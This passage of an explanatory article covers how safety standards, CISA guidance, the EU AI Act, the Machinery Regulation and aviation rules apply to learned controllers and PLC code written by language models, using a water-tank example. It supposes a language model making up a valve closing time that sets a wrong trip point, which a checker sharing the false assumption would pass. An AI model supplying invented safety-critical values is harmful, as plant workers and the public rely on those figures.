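A strict reading would rule out some of the best-documented industrial uses. At Yokkaichi, the learned controller moved valves without a person approving each command, but operators could switch it off and conventional interlocks stayed active. That arrangement follows the advice on fallbacks. Approving each command would do little to protect a tank that can overflow in 40 seconds, because a distracted operator could miss the danger. An automatic monitor is better protection.

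### Fixed code written by a language model

Most of the agencies' reasoning doesn't apply to a program that a language model wrote and a separate tool checked. The running program has no built-in randomness, can't invent a sensor reading and takes no longer to run than any other PLC program. The guidance focuses on machine learning, language models and AI agents, and it classifies ladder logic as automation without machine learning.

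Even if a language model is not used during operation, it can introduce false information when it writes the control program. For example, it could make up a valve closing time of 2 seconds and calculate that the valve should start to close at a level of 2.72 m instead of 2.66 m. A checker would approve the program if the checker's plant model contained the same false closing time. The language model's error would then determine this trip point, which is one of the most important safety decisions in the program.

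The advice therefore applies more to the choice of hazards, limits and assumptions than to the code. A language model can draft the program without deciding what is safe if engineers measure the valve, calculate 2.66 m and write the property themselves. If the model supplies those values and a person merely clicks "approve", the company is relying on the model's judgement, even though the final code is fixed.

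The guidance also applies if the program is updated automatically. Where AI actively changes control logic, CISA and its partners recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors, or changes of state to bring in a person. If a language model rewrites the monitor every night, the update process needs to stop and involve a person before each installation. The agencies are also concerned that people who rely on AI may lose the skills to work without it. This applies even to fixed code, because an engineer who no longer writes PLC programs may become worse at reviewing them.

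### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats some AI safety components as high-risk, including those used in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity and in managing road traffic. It also treats as high-risk the AI safety components in certain products that need an independent assessment under other EU laws. After an amendment in July 2026, the duties for the first group start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in products start on 2 August 2028.

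A neural network that monitors the tank through a camera and closes the second valve would probably be high-risk, because its purpose is to prevent a flood. The classification of a learned controller that only fills the tank is less clear, because the Act's explanatory text describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function, and a tank can't function without something to fill it.

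It is even harder to say whether the Act covers an installed PLC program written by AI. The more natural reading is that it does not, because the Act defines an AI system by how it works, not by who wrote it. Under that definition, an AI system infers from its inputs how to produce outputs, and a program that closes a valve at a fixed level hardly does that. However, the explanatory text excludes systems whose rules were defined solely by people, and here a language model wrote the rules.

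Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must manage its risks, document its design and data, provide for logs and human oversight, and show that it is accurate and robust. Providers of AI for infrastructure can generally assess their own compliance. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but if a system keeps learning, changes that the provider described in the original assessment don't count as substantial. The FDA can similarly approve planned changes to medical devices.

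### Machinery and aircraft

From 20 January 2027, the EU Machinery Regulation requires manufacturers to have an independent body assess safety components whose behaviour is fully or partly "self-evolving" through machine learning. A fixed program for a factory gripper doesn't evolve, so it shouldn't need this assessment just because a language model wrote it. It is less clear whether the requirement covers a neural network that stopped learning before installation, because its behaviour came from machine learning but no longer changes. Manufacturers also have to check which AI Act duties apply to machinery after the 2026 amendment.

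The regulation also covers changes made through software. Anyone who makes a substantial modification takes on the manufacturer's duties if the manufacturer didn't plan for the change and it creates a new hazard or increases a risk enough to need new protection. A factory that replaces the gripper's safety program with AI-written code could therefore become legally responsible for the modified machine.

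An aviation authority must approve aircraft and their safety-critical equipment. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance for machine learning that assists people or teams with them. The guidance does not yet cover more independent AI. Applicants must define the conditions in which the system will operate, show that the training data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and its installed version. The model must stop learning before approval. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first formal specifications for trustworthy AI. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) likewise distinguishes AI that has finished learning from AI that continues to learn in service.

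Under DO-178C, the standard for conventional aviation software, developers must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required step and nobody verifies its output. A language model can therefore draft code without qualification if the developers carry out all the usual checks. If a model checker replaces some of those checks, they must qualify the model checker. The collision avoidance system ACAS Xa is a precedent for approving the result of automated design. A computer optimised its table of advisories, but the equipment on the aircraft uses a fixed, tested version.

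### Changes and responsibility

| Source | Before use | After a change | Who answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Hazard analysis, verification, testing and independent assessment | Impact analysis and repeat checks of the affected parts | The organisation responsible for each stage, including modification |
| Guidance from CISA and partners (voluntary) | Tests outside production and a fallback without AI | Repeat validation and monitoring | The people who own and operate the plant |
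| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Documentation, oversight measures and a conformity assessment | New assessment if the change is substantial | The provider, with separate duties for the user |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Conformity assessment, by an independent body for some machine learning | New assessment if the change is substantial | The manufacturer, or whoever makes the substantial change |
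| EU aviation rules | Approval by the authority | New approval for significant changes | The holder of the approval |

None of these rules lets a company pass responsibility to the AI. EL-Sayed adds that developers who use a tool are responsible for qualifying it, although the tool's supplier can help by providing test results and documents. A company could try to recover its losses from the language model's supplier under their contract, but it is still accountable to the assessor for the program it installed.

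People harmed by a faulty product can also seek compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect it introduces in a later update, and someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control can be liable as its manufacturer. A company that doesn't record which software version was running at the time of an accident may be unable to show whose change caused the harm.

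Responsibility is most likely to become unclear when the equipment changes but the software does not. If a contractor fits a stronger pump, the program, its fingerprint and its certificate all stay the same, but the monitor's trip point of 2.66 m becomes too high. A rule that requires a new check only after a software update would not cover this change. The water company therefore needs a named person who must approve changes to the code, pump, valve and sensor, and who can keep the tank out of service until someone has recalculated the trip point.
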